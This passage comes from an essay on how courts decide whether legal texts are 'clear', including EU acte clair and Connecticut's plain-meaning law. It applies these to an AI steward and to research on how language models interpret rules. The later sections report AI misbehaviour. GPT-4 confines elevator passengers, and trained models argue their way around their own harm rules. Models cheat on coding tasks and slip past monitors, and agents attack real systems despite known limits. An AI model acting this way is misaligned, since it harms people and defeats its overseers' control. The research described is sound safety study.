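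National courts nevertheless found plenty of them. For the Court of Justice's *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019), the Court's research staff examined courts of last instance in all 28 countries that then belonged to the EU. In none of them did judges work through the *CILFIT* conditions systematically. They often discussed whichever conditions would support "the conclusion they intend to reach". Some repeated the requirement that other courts must find the matter obvious without checking what those courts had said, and Britain's House of Lords declined to refer although courts in other countries had ruled the other way. When judges compared languages, they usually looked at two or three. (Lithuania's Supreme Court once checked every version except the Hungarian and the Irish. As in *Pulsifer*, the trouble was the word "and", which the other versions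 gave as "or".)

The researchers listed fifteen countries where courts had applied the test laxly, including Ireland. But Krommendijk (2020), who interviewed Irish judges and analysed all their decisions on references since 2013, found that the judges had applied *CILFIT* "rather faithfully". Krommendijk's evidence on Ireland is more detailed, and the Court of Justice has an interest in receiving references. A court that skipped the conditions may still have been right to call the law clear, since a provision can be clear in every language even if nobody has checked. According to Limante (2016), the Court of Justice has not applied the conditions consistently or rigidly either.

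In *Ferreira da Silva* (2015), the Court of Justice also considered how much disagreement among judges should count. It held that contradictory rulings within one country do not by themselves oblige that country's supreme court to refer the question to the Court of Justice, but that the supreme court must do so if the same concept has also caused frequent difficulty in other member states. Requiring difficulty in other states addresses Justice Marshall's worry in *Moskal* about a single outlying court.

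### A duty to explain

The Court of Justice revised the test in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021). It kept the three exceptions but accepted that judges cannot reasonably compare every language version of a provision, as Verfassungsblog (2021) reports. It also required a court of last instance that decides a question itself instead of referring it to explain which exception applies, which makes it harder to find EU law clear without giving reasons. *If You Love Somebody Set Them Free* nonetheless concludes that the ruling made it easier in important respects to find EU law clear.

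The Court of Justice's *Remling* (2026) shows how much the Dutch Council of State had left unexplained. A Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch applied for a residence permit, and Dutch officials refused because he already had one in Spain. The Council thought existing case law clearly answered his argument under EU law. It proposed to dismiss his appeal with a standard formula that included the sentence "There is no need to give further reasons for this finding." Its immigration chamber had issued 11,047 rulings on the merits in four years, 85% of them in summary form.

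The Court of Justice held that such a formula is not enough. Whenever a party has relied on EU law, a court of last instance must explain "specifically and concretely" why an exception applies, even if nobody asked for a reference. The explanation can be brief if the question is irrelevant or identical to one the Court of Justice has already answered, and the court can adopt a lower court's reasons if those deal with the point. A court that relies on obviousness will generally have to say more, including why it is convinced that other courts of last instance would find the answer equally obvious, though it does not have to prove in detail that they would.

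The man's lawyer, Ellen Gelok, told Courthouse News that this effectively ends standardised reasoning. If judges must give reasons, critics should at least have something to check, though the war crimes experiment suggests that a biased judge may still write good reasons.

### How often Swedish courts keep the question

Most research on references covers only the questions that courts referred. Nilsson (2026), in *The Questions That Never Came*, also looked for questions they did not refer, and found 728 Swedish cases from 2013 to 2021 in which a judgment or case file showed that someone had raised the possibility of a reference. The courts made a reference in 60 of these cases (8%). Where a party had proposed a reference, courts of last instance made one 14% of the time.

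Treating the other 86% as evasions would be wrong, because many requests are weak, and in 85 cases, across all levels of court, a party wanted a reference only if it was otherwise going to lose. Judges also handed over questions without being asked, initiating 42% of the references themselves. When judges had raised the idea and at least one party objected, they still referred in 11 of 12 cases.

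Nilsson's other study classified the reasons that courts gave for not referring a question to the Court of Justice. Of the 156 reasons given by courts of last instance, 40% were that EU law was irrelevant, 31% were that the Court had already answered the question, and only 11% were *acte clair*. Two of the 17 *acte clair* claims involved comparing language versions.

So *acte clair* is probably not the main way in which Swedish supreme courts avoid referring questions to the EU Court of Justice. But a court could avoid a demanding clarity test by saying that EU law is irrelevant. Nilsson cites a warning from 1966 that judges could "circuminterpret" EU law by deciding cases on national law instead. Neither study shows how often this happens, because Nilsson did not try to judge whether each reason was correct. The figures also leave out most cases in which the supreme courts refused permission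 to appeal, where judges tend to explain their decisions least.

### What a wrong finding costs

In *Köbler* (2003), an Austrian professor sued Austria for damages after its highest administrative court withdrew its reference to the Court of Justice and then misread EU law. The Court of Justice held that a state can be liable for a supreme court's mistake, but only if the error is manifest, and decided that this one was not.

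The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also bring infringement proceedings against the state. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice held for the first time that a country had broken EU law because its supreme court had failed to refer a question to the Court of Justice. France's Conseil d'État had decided for itself that an earlier ruling on British taxes did not apply to a French one. The Court of Justice read the law differently and reasoned that this difference showed there had been room for doubt. On that reasoning, a court of last instance that decides a question itself and gets it wrong can hardly ever defend its finding that the law was clear, which gives it a strong incentive to refer. But a different reading does not prove that there was room for doubt, since a court can also misread a clear text.

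The threat of proceedings had little visible effect in Sweden. In 2004 the Commission objected that Swedish supreme courts were refusing appeals without explaining why they had not referred questions to the Court of Justice. Sweden passed a law requiring reasons, and the Commission dropped the matter. Bo Svensson, a former president of the Supreme Court, told Swedish radio that the court would "continue to act as it always has". In 2019 the Court of Justice's researchers reported that Swedish courts were still somewhat reluctant to refer questions and to explain why they had not.

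The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, protects litigants from arbitrary refusals to refer. It expects a national court to give reasons if a party asked for a reference, but it has accepted brief ones, and it does not decide whether EU law was clear. At the time of the survey, constitutional courts in nine EU countries reviewed refusals in a similar way. Those in Spain, Slovenia and Slovakia had occasionally asked or told another court to refer, but most checked whether the reasons were adequate, not whether there was reasonable doubt.

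All these sanctions fall on the state or undo the judgment. Italian law also allows judges to be held personally liable. In *Centro Petroli Roma*, the Italian Council of State referred a question to the Court of Justice even though it thought the national rules on fuel warehouses were compatible with EU law, noting that its judges might be personally liable if they refused. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court replied that judges who give reasons for not referring a question cannot be liable merely for that refusal. A heavy penalty for wrongly finding a text clear may therefore lead judges to call clear texts doubtful. That could be acceptable in a charter if the only result is a delay, but much less so if people drown during the delay.

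### Connecticut's plain-meaning law

Connecticut's legislature tried to control the state's courts by telling them what to do with a clear text. Robert Courchesne had killed a pregnant woman, and her baby died weeks after an emergency delivery. State law allowed the death penalty for a double murder committed in an especially cruel manner, and the court had to decide whether both killings had to be cruel. In *State of Connecticut v. Robert Courchesne* (2003), a majority of the Connecticut Supreme Court held that one was enough. It also abandoned the plain meaning rule, under which judges do not look beyond a clear text. The law firm Halloran Sage counted only two other states, Texas and Alaska, that took the same approach.

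The legislature responded that year with section 1-2z of the state's General Statutes, which requires judges to start with the text of a statute and its relationship to other statutes. If the meaning is "plain and unambiguous" and does not produce "absurd or unworkable results", they may not consider other evidence of it, such as legislative history.

Under section 1-2z, a finding of clarity restrains the judge, so a judge who wants to use legislative history has a reason to find the text unclear. The judge can also rely on the exception for unworkable results. *Rivers v. New Britain* (2008) concerned a city's responsibility for a sidewalk next to state-owned land. *Recent Connecticut Cases* quotes one judge, Bishop, who concluded that the governing statute was unworkable when the landowner was the state, so section 1-2z did not prevent a court from looking at other evidence. Bishop may well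 have been right, since the legislature wrote the exception for statutes that don't work.

Judges have also disagreed about whether a text is plain. In a 2022 tax case, the majority held that a law requiring property owners to "submit" information by a deadline plainly meant that the assessor had to receive it by then. *Seramonte Associates, LLC v. Hamden (Concurrence)* points out that "submit" can mean either to send or to deliver, that the dictionary gives both meanings in one entry, and that some courts had adopted the meaning the majority called implausible. As in *Pulsifer*, the majority may have had the better reading, but other courts' rulings make it hard to call the alternative unreasonable.

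Other cases are easier, such as a 2025 ruling published by the Connecticut Judicial Branch, in which the state's Supreme Court relied on plain language to cancel an order that a defendant pay 30% of a $1 million bond in cash. These opinions can't show how often judges get around section 1-2z. Samaha's survey, mostly of state judges, gives some reason to think it is uncommon, because judges who liked legislative history were barely more likely than others to find texts unclear. But the legislature did not define "plain" or let anyone but judges decide what was plain, so it had little protection against the judges who disagreed with it.

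### Separating the clarity finding

In the EU, one court decides whether a text is clear, and if it finds a doubt, it loses control of the question to a second court, which interprets the text. A charter's drafters could do the reverse and have an outside body, such as a court or a panel of readers, decide only whether the clause is clear. If that body found "emergency" unclear, the restraint rule would apply and the town above the steward's dam would stay where it was, without anyone having to choose the best reading.

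The drafters could also let more than one person raise the question. Lenaerts (2026) stresses in *A Constructive Dialogue* that any national court may refer a question to the Court of Justice and that no higher court or national rule may stop it. Lenaerts is president of the court that receives these references, and he writes from that position, but the safeguard is real because a supreme court cannot block a question that a lower court has already sent. A charter could give the same right to any resident of the town. It could also treat disagreement within the deciding body as doubt about the text's meaning. Courts in Greece and the United Kingdom have generally done this when their judges disagreed, though the Court of Justice's researchers found more courts that had not.

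Timing matters because an interpreter that already wants a result may read the text differently. Judges at 22 Swedish courts told Nilsson that decisions about references nearly always appear in the final judgment, so the parties usually learn that the court considers the law clear when they learn who won. The EU cannot easily separate the decision about clarity from the decision on the case, because the Court of Justice does not answer hypothetical questions. A charter could allow such questions and require the steward to ask what "emergency" covers before it surveys any dams, but the answer might miss facts that matter. As a compromise, the charter could have the steward give the outside body the facts but not its plan, and ask whether a wall that will probably fail within ten years is an "emergency". The outside body might guess the plan, but it would not have spent months working on it.

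Someone must also bear the burden of proving that a text is clear or unclear. The demanding version of lenity puts it on the defendant, who loses unless the statute is grievously ambiguous. Under *Remling*, the court that claims clarity bears the burden, and it breaks EU law if it gives no specific reasons, even if the text was clear. The charter could treat every clause that authorises drastic action as unclear until the outside body confirms the steward's reading. The town would then stay if the outside body were slow, divided or unable to follow the argument.

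Damages and fines would mean little to an AI steward, but losing some of its discretion might matter. For example, one wrong finding of clarity could require it to send every disputed clause to the outside body for a year. The penalty should not depend on bad faith, because judges also make this mistake when they are sincerely overconfident in a reading.

### Delay, overload and a second body's interests

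The Court of Justice received the Dutch reference in *Remling* in December 2023 and answered in March 2026, more than six years after officials first refused the permit. The case then went back to the Dutch court. An answer that takes two years would be tolerable for a dam that will probably last several more, but useless for one already cracking. The Court has an urgent procedure, under which it answered *Lin*, a Romanian criminal case from 2023, by July of that year. A charter could go further and let the steward take reversible steps while waiting for an answer, such as moving people to hotels for a week.

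Overload is harder to solve. The Dutch immigration chamber issued about 9,400 summary rulings in four years. If it had referred a tenth of them, it would have sent some 940 questions, more than twice the 397 that all Romanian courts sent between 2007 and 2025. An AI steward that interprets its charter many times a day could overwhelm any group of human reviewers. The drafters could require confirmation only for drastic actions and have the outside body check a random sample of the rest. Sampling 5% of the Dutch chamber's summary rulings would mean about 117 cases a year, which a small staff could read. Sampling would miss most individual errors, so it suits small decisions much better than drastic ones such as the removal of a town.

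An outside body may also want power for itself. Every reference gives the Court of Justice a chance to shape the law, and it has the final say on the limits of its own authority. In June 2021, Romania's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a Court of Justice ruling from three weeks earlier, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. Poland's Constitutional Court made a similar claim, and the Court of Justice ruled against Poland in December 2025. Lenaerts argues that EU law could not be uniform if each national court decided when the Court of Justice had gone too far. That is true, but it doesn't show that the Court of Justice never goes too far. The problem would be smaller if the outside body decided only whether the text is clear, because it could then block the steward but not order it to do anything. It could still block too much, so somebody would need the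 power to replace its members or overrule it.

The second body also depends on what the first one tells it. In the EU, the national court establishes the facts, decides whether EU law is relevant and writes the question. *Centro Petroli Roma* was referred to Luxembourg twice, partly because the first answer, in 2022, explained the *acte clair* test without interpreting the directive on fuel warehouses. The Court of Justice also hears from others. In *Remling*, the applicant, four governments and the Commission submitted observations. A charter could likewise let residents and independent engineers give their own account of the dam, but they would need access to the steward's data and enough skill to understand it. Otherwise the outside body might spend months on the meaning of "emergency" and never learn that lowering the reservoir would keep the dam standing for another thirty years.

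## What language models do with unclear rules

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already interpret rules that their developers write for them. In one test, researchers had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good.

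*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses this story to show that a model has to choose among readings of a rule before it can obey it. GPT-4 first took "harm" to mean infection, and later took it to include confinement as well. The story comes from a single conversation with a model from 2023, but the researchers also measured how often newer models read the same rule differently.

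### Five readers of the same rule

He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic, which makes Claude, published in 2023, and rewrote each as a command about what a response "must" do. They asked five freely available models, released in 2024 and 2025, whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

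These figures probably overstate how unclear the rules are when they matter. Many everyday conversations must have had nothing to do with the rule being applied. If a user asks for a bread recipe, for example, it is odd to ask whether the recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's original principles also told a model to choose the better of two replies, whereas the rewritten rules required it to say whether a single reply was good enough. And a conversation counted if just one of the five readers dissented, so one poor reader could account for much of the disagreement.

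The researchers also told the models to read each rule narrowly and then broadly, and looked at the conversations where this changed the answer. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though not for every rule. This doesn't show whether they lean towards restraint, because a broad reading can widen an exception as well as a ban. In the steward's charter, a broad reading of the emergency exception would allow the town to be emptied, while a broad reading of the ban on removing people from their homes would prevent that.

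### Two ways to make models agree

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers think a reply complies with a rule, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split scores 0.72, and an eleven-to-one split scores 0.41.

As one remedy, they told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They wrote twelve instructions based on legal canons and tried them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, this time with 5,000 conversations. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

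Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. If eleven of twelve methods give the same answer and the drafters keep only the twelfth and one other, the entropy rises from 0.41 to 1. Requiring a single method avoids this problem, but it can hide a real doubt. If a charter's drafters told ten AI readers to interpret "emergency" by its purpose, all ten might agree that it covers the dam, yet a resident who thinks an emergency must be sudden would be as reasonable as before. Agreement among AI readers is better evidence of clarity if they have used different methods.

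The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged replies under each wording using each of twelve interpretive instructions. The researchers kept wordings that produced little disagreement and that most of their seven human reviewers thought did not substantially change the rule's meaning. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations.

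| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "must discourage and oppose" | "must not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "must respect" | "must not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "must respect" | "must not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
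| Overall threats to humanity | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The improvement is large, but the first three rules now require less. A bread recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, but nobody could say it promotes torture. The new wording produces agreement by dropping a duty to speak up, and it leaves "cruelty" as vague as before. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its makers' intent.

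A charter's drafters could still use the method before the steward starts work, since it would find words that readers dispute while the drafters can still decide what they want. If the steward did the rewriting, it could settle the dispute over the dam by redefining "emergency".

### The same question in nine forms

Some judges have started asking chatbots what words mean. In the insurance case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the word's ordinary meaning and argued that they could be a good guide because their training text ranges from dissertations to gossip and comment threads.

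Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 15 models with 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked about each dispute in nine ways. In one form the model had to say whether John was covered, in another whether it disagreed with the statement that John was not covered, and in others it had to choose between two options. A consistent reader would reach the same result in all nine forms, but the models did so in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

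That figure makes the better models look worse than they were, because several of the models were tiny and questions like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" confuse people too. GPT-4 reached the same result in at least seven of the nine forms of the question for 125 of the 138 disputes. But simple rewording could greatly change the results even for fairly large models. Two versions of Llama-70B were asked whether they agreed that the person was covered, and then whether they agreed that the person was *not* covered. The share of disputes in which they found coverage shifted by about 45 percentage points. Someone who wanted a particular answer could keep rephrasing the question until a model gave it. Purushothama and colleagues report that Choi found similar instability with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes.

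The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had read the same disputes for an earlier study. The best match came from GPT-4 on the plain yes-or-no question. Its answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. The larger Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 52%, and no other model got above 27%. Even after the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cutoff for GPT-4, it matched the majority in only 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor filled an upstairs bathtub with paint and the tub cracked. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

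These findings all come from models that are now old, and the researchers looked at the first word of each answer rather than letting the models reason at length. The bigger models did better, and a far more capable model would probably not be confused by the word "not". A loaded question about the dam might still sway it, because the facts each side would stress are relevant to the answer.

Neither study asked the models whether the text was clear. In Purushothama and colleagues' study, the models could answer only yes or no, while the people could also say that they couldn't decide. A model that always picks a side may be able to detect that readers are divided, but these tests would not show it. The tests are better evidence of whether models would be reliable members of a panel of readers than of whether a model would acknowledge that a restraint rule applies.

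### Learning to argue a rule away

The mistakes in the insurance study did not consistently favour one side. A model can also learn to favour a particular result through reinforcement learning, which makes some outputs more common by rewarding them. If the rewarded behaviour breaks a written rule, the model may learn to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to do things such as answer harmful requests or prefer a reward now to a bigger one later. They then put principles in its instructions that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and its reasoning became more strained. In one case, its reasoning was that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would "get people angry, thus raising awareness". A second AI model scored how strained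 the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers also scored 50 samples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the second model's.

The set-up made excuses more likely, because for most tasks the model had to give its own assessment of the right answer before going through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried simply telling the model to follow the principles. It followed them more often, but in most of the tasks it still followed them less as training continued.

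They then tested whether the excuses convinced other models. A copy of the original small model judged whether each answer followed the principles, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning included. In a growing number of cases, it spotted the violation in the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did this in at most two of about 60 cases.

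This is a reason for anyone checking the AI steward to form a view of the word "emergency" before reading its four hundred pages of argument. Samaha's idea of withholding a source from judges until they have ruled on clarity has the same rationale. The stronger model's success is encouraging, but it was judging a weaker model, so we can't infer how well a reviewer would do against an interpreter far more capable than the reviewer.

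Howe and Carroll introduced their model's principles only after the conflicting training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the principles into the model first. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, and taught it a constitution that included a rule against helping cause serious harm. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems.

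The constitution slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. After 60 rounds of the harmful training, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of the reworded requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 rounds the rates were about equal, but the reasoning was still very different. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules didn't cover the request. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. One model described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Another, asked how to use stolen credit cards without getting caught, reasoned that the rule against serious harm allowed it to help because nobody would be physically hurt.

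This is very close to manufactured clarity. "Serious harm" is vague, and whether it covers a petty fraud is arguable, but the model limited the phrase to physical injury without explanation. The answer that training had rewarded depended on that limit. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals, and giving them reasons for the rules helped little. Khursheed and colleagues do cite another 2026 experiment, by Li and others, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. The two results may be compatible, since Li's group did not then reward the models for breaking the rules.

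A separate AI judge recognised the excuses, and the researchers suggest that developers could watch for such arguments during training. In another experiment, they rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tests, monitoring models caught fewer of the cheats by models with a constitution, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. The result therefore doesn't show that their arguments persuaded the monitors.

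Khursheed and colleagues describe their training as deliberately artificial. They used one small model, and half of each batch contained the trigger for bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to read its own rules in a self-serving way, but not how often that happens in ordinary training or in the largest models. Khursheed and colleagues also mention two recent incidents with commercial systems. A Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. A better test for unclear text would not have stopped either attack, because the Claude model avoided a limit by getting the facts wrong, and the OpenAI agents seem to have understood the limit and ignored it.

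### Who decides under the companies' own documents

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgment gives the model more to interpret, so the Spec's instructions for cases of doubt matter.

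According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to satisfy each plausible meaning, ask for clarification where needed, or offer a safer alternative. The document warns against reading instructions only literally, and against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A model may predict what a user would choose after more thought, but must not treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The same applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including the Model Spec. A steward following this approach could not move the town just because it was confident the charter's drafters would agree.

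These provisions restrain a model that notices its instructions are unclear. A model that finds them clear has no reason to ask, so the model is still the first to decide whether the text is clear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. The company can therefore overrule a model's reading by changing the text or the training, but it would usually do so after the model had acted.

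One provision that Mowshowitz quotes leaves the model less to decide. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This works like a clear-statement rule, because only an explicit instruction lifts the requirement, however good the evidence that a target is fake. The Claude model went wrong by relying on such evidence.

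In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, before the reorganisation, OpenAI also directs models to the preamble when it is unclear how the Model Spec applies. An appeal to purpose can favour drastic action, as it would in the steward's case, but OpenAI limits this danger by adding that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude relies more on broad principles. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that many parts of it lack clear-cut rules. He adds that it does help with interpretation, through definitions, worked examples, a ranking of priorities, some hard constraints, and a distinction between strong and weak duties. Anthropic can decide what these say, but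 Claude has to apply them to each new request, so Claude too makes the first decision about whether a principle covers the case.

Models also interpreted the rules in the training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. According to He and colleagues, a model criticised draft answers using a randomly chosen principle, and a model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. The method did not separately check whether the principle applied to the situation. If the judging model misread a principle, training would pass the misreading on to the finished model, which might then treat the principle as clear.

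Even a well-written provision on doubt works only if models follow it. When OpenAI measured how well its models complied with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect" the October version. A company can retrain a model after a mistaken reading, but that would be little use to the people below the dam if the steward had already moved them.

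## Whether a superintelligent interpreter would find any text unclear

Today's language models often disagree about what a rule means, but a far more capable system might never find a text unclear. A charter's restraint rule would then never apply. People who expect this may be relying on any of three claims, which are easy to run together:

- Every text has a right answer that enough analysis will find.
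- A powerful enough interpreter will feel certain of its answer.
- A powerful enough interpreter can make any reading look certain to other people.

In all three cases the AI steward would announce that "emergency" clearly covers the dam. But the cases are different, because a question can have an answer that nobody is sure of, someone can be certain about a question that has no answer, and someone can convince others of a claim they doubt themselves.

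### Hercules and the right answer

Ronald Dworkin is the best-known defender of the view that legal questions have right answers. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The public is divided about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and hardly any legislator had thought about it. Many lawyers would say that the statute leaves the question open. Dworkin replies that the vagueness of "sacrilegious" is only one of the facts a judge must consider, along with the legislators' aims, public attitudes and the rest of the law. Together, these facts may still show whether the contract is valid.

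Dworkin holds that a legal claim is true if it follows from the best justification of the settled law. A justification must fit the existing rules and decisions, and if two fit equally well, the morally better one wins. He compares this to a game in which readers of *David Copperfield* argue about things Dickens left out. Dickens never mentions an affair between David and his friend Steerforth, but players could argue that one would explain what David did later. They may have good reasons for an answer they cannot prove. If nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type-A blood, that question has no right answer within the game. Dworkin thinks a developed legal system has so much settled material that ties between two theories in how well they fit it would be "so rare as to be exotic".

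No real judge could work out the best justification of an entire legal system, so Dworkin imagined one who could, named Hercules. Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, explains that Hercules uses the same material as other judges but grasps all of it. A superintelligent interpreter sounds much like him. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could explain past cases more objectively than judges do because it would not be aiming at a political result. That is possible, but Howe and Carroll's experiments show that training can teach a model to argue for a result.

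Even Hercules needs moral questions to have right answers, because Dworkin treats legal arguments as arguments of political morality, as Guest (2016) stresses in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* grants that an instruction to follow justice is empty unless people can agree to some extent on what justice means. A reader who doubts that moral questions have right answers has little reason to expect Hercules to find one in every hard case.

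Even if Dworkin is right, the steward could still find its charter unclear. Dworkin says ties are more likely in an immature legal system with few settled rules, and a new charter with only a handful of rulings resembles one. He also accepts that competent lawyers may disagree about a question that has a right answer. If reasonable disagreement is enough to trigger a restraint rule, the rule applies even when one side is right.

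Dworkin also mentions a restraint rule under which a vague statute changes the law only as far as the "indisputable core" of its wording requires. He doesn't find this rule attractive, but he uses it to show that a vague word can have a definite legal effect. Under a similar rule in the charter, the right answer to whether the steward may move the town would be no, because "emergency" is vague. Hercules would have to take that rule into account like any other part of the charter, so every legal question could have a right answer without every word being clear.

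### Boundaries that nobody can see

A dam that will fail tonight is an emergency. If a dam that will fail in a given number of days is an emergency, one more day surely makes no difference. But repeating that step 36,500 times implies that a dam that will fail in a century is an emergency too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap", because the same reasoning applies to the grains in a heap of sand.

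Timothy Williamson's solution is to deny that one more day never makes a difference. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, defends against a critic, statements about borderline cases are true or false but we cannot know which. There is then a last day on which the dam still counts as an emergency. One of the arguments that Hunt sets out for this theory runs roughly as follows:

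1. Suppose the sentence "this is an emergency" is neither true nor false.
2. The sentence is true if this is an emergency, and false if it is not.
3. So this is not an emergency, and it is also not the case that it is not an emergency, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, but someone who thinks that vague sentences can lack a truth value will probably reject the second step.

Williamson also imagines speakers who know everything. If someone asked one of them about the dam repeatedly, adding a day each time, the speaker would at some point stop answering "yes". Everyone else would find the stopping place surprising, because they couldn't have predicted it from what they know about the word.

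Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that the meaning of most words depends on how people use them. If people had used "emergency" slightly differently, its boundary would have been in a slightly different place, and nobody would have noticed. "Gold" is different because nature fixes its boundary, so calling some fool's gold "gold" by mistake does not change which metal the word names.

A superintelligent interpreter would know far more about usage than any person, so it might narrow the range in which the boundary could lie. It might even conclude that ten years is well outside that range, so the text would be clear and the town would stay. But the theory gives no reason to think it could find the exact day. Someone who accepts Williamson's view should therefore expect an honest steward to report doubt about some cases, even though each has a right answer. Hunt adds that in law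 we can also be ignorant of how to weigh competing principles, which a survey of usage would not resolve.

The boundary between clear and unclear cases is also vague. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed punishing people for failing to rescue someone only when they clearly could have done so without unreasonable risk. Hunt objects that it may be unclear whether a case is clear. A charter's restraint rule has the same problem, which the drafters could reduce by telling the steward to hold back whenever it doubts whether a clause is clear. That rule would still have a vague boundary, but the steward could not use doubt about the boundary as a reason to act.

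### The legal singularity

Some lawyers expect computers to end legal uncertainty. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, coined the term "legal singularity" in 2016 and later wrote a book about it with Abdi Aidid. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* defines it as a future in which technology keeps the law functionally complete, meaning practically any legal question would get an immediate and just answer. In the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, they predict that law would be much more complex than today but easier for people to know. Greater certainty is attractive partly because uncertainty favours those who can afford good lawyers.

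Their evidence that this is feasible includes models that predict rulings on one doctrine of American tax law with more than 90% accuracy, according to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026). But predicting a court's decision is different from showing that the text settled it. A program might correctly predict, with certainty, that five justices will side with the government and four with the defendant, and that split would be good evidence that the statute was unclear. Also, if the steward has the final say on the charter, the only decision it can predict is its own.

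Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where a language model called Judge.AI decides every case. Anyone can ask it in advance whether an action is legal, and its answer binds it in any later case. Kieffaber tells readers to assume that the system works and concludes that it offers "perfect predictability". It would give people fair warning, but it would be just as predictable if it had settled every doubtful clause by tossing a coin and storing the result. Kieffaber also stipulates that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy, which assumes that words have exact meanings.

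Markou argues that a legal singularity would move discretion elsewhere, such as to the choice of training texts, the features and thresholds a model uses, and the handling of exceptions. In the dam example, a steward trained mainly on disaster-relief laws might read "emergency" broadly, while one trained on news reports of fires and crashes might read it narrowly. Each could answer instantly and consistently, but whoever chose the training texts would have settled the dispute without having to defend a reading of the charter.

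Markou and Simon Deakin also argue that machine learning can model how courts correct past errors, but not how lawyers extend old concepts to new facts, sometimes breaking with precedent. This seems a weak basis for predictions about superintelligence, since a system far better than the best lawyers could presumably extend concepts too. It is harder to say whether its extension was already part of the law or is something new.

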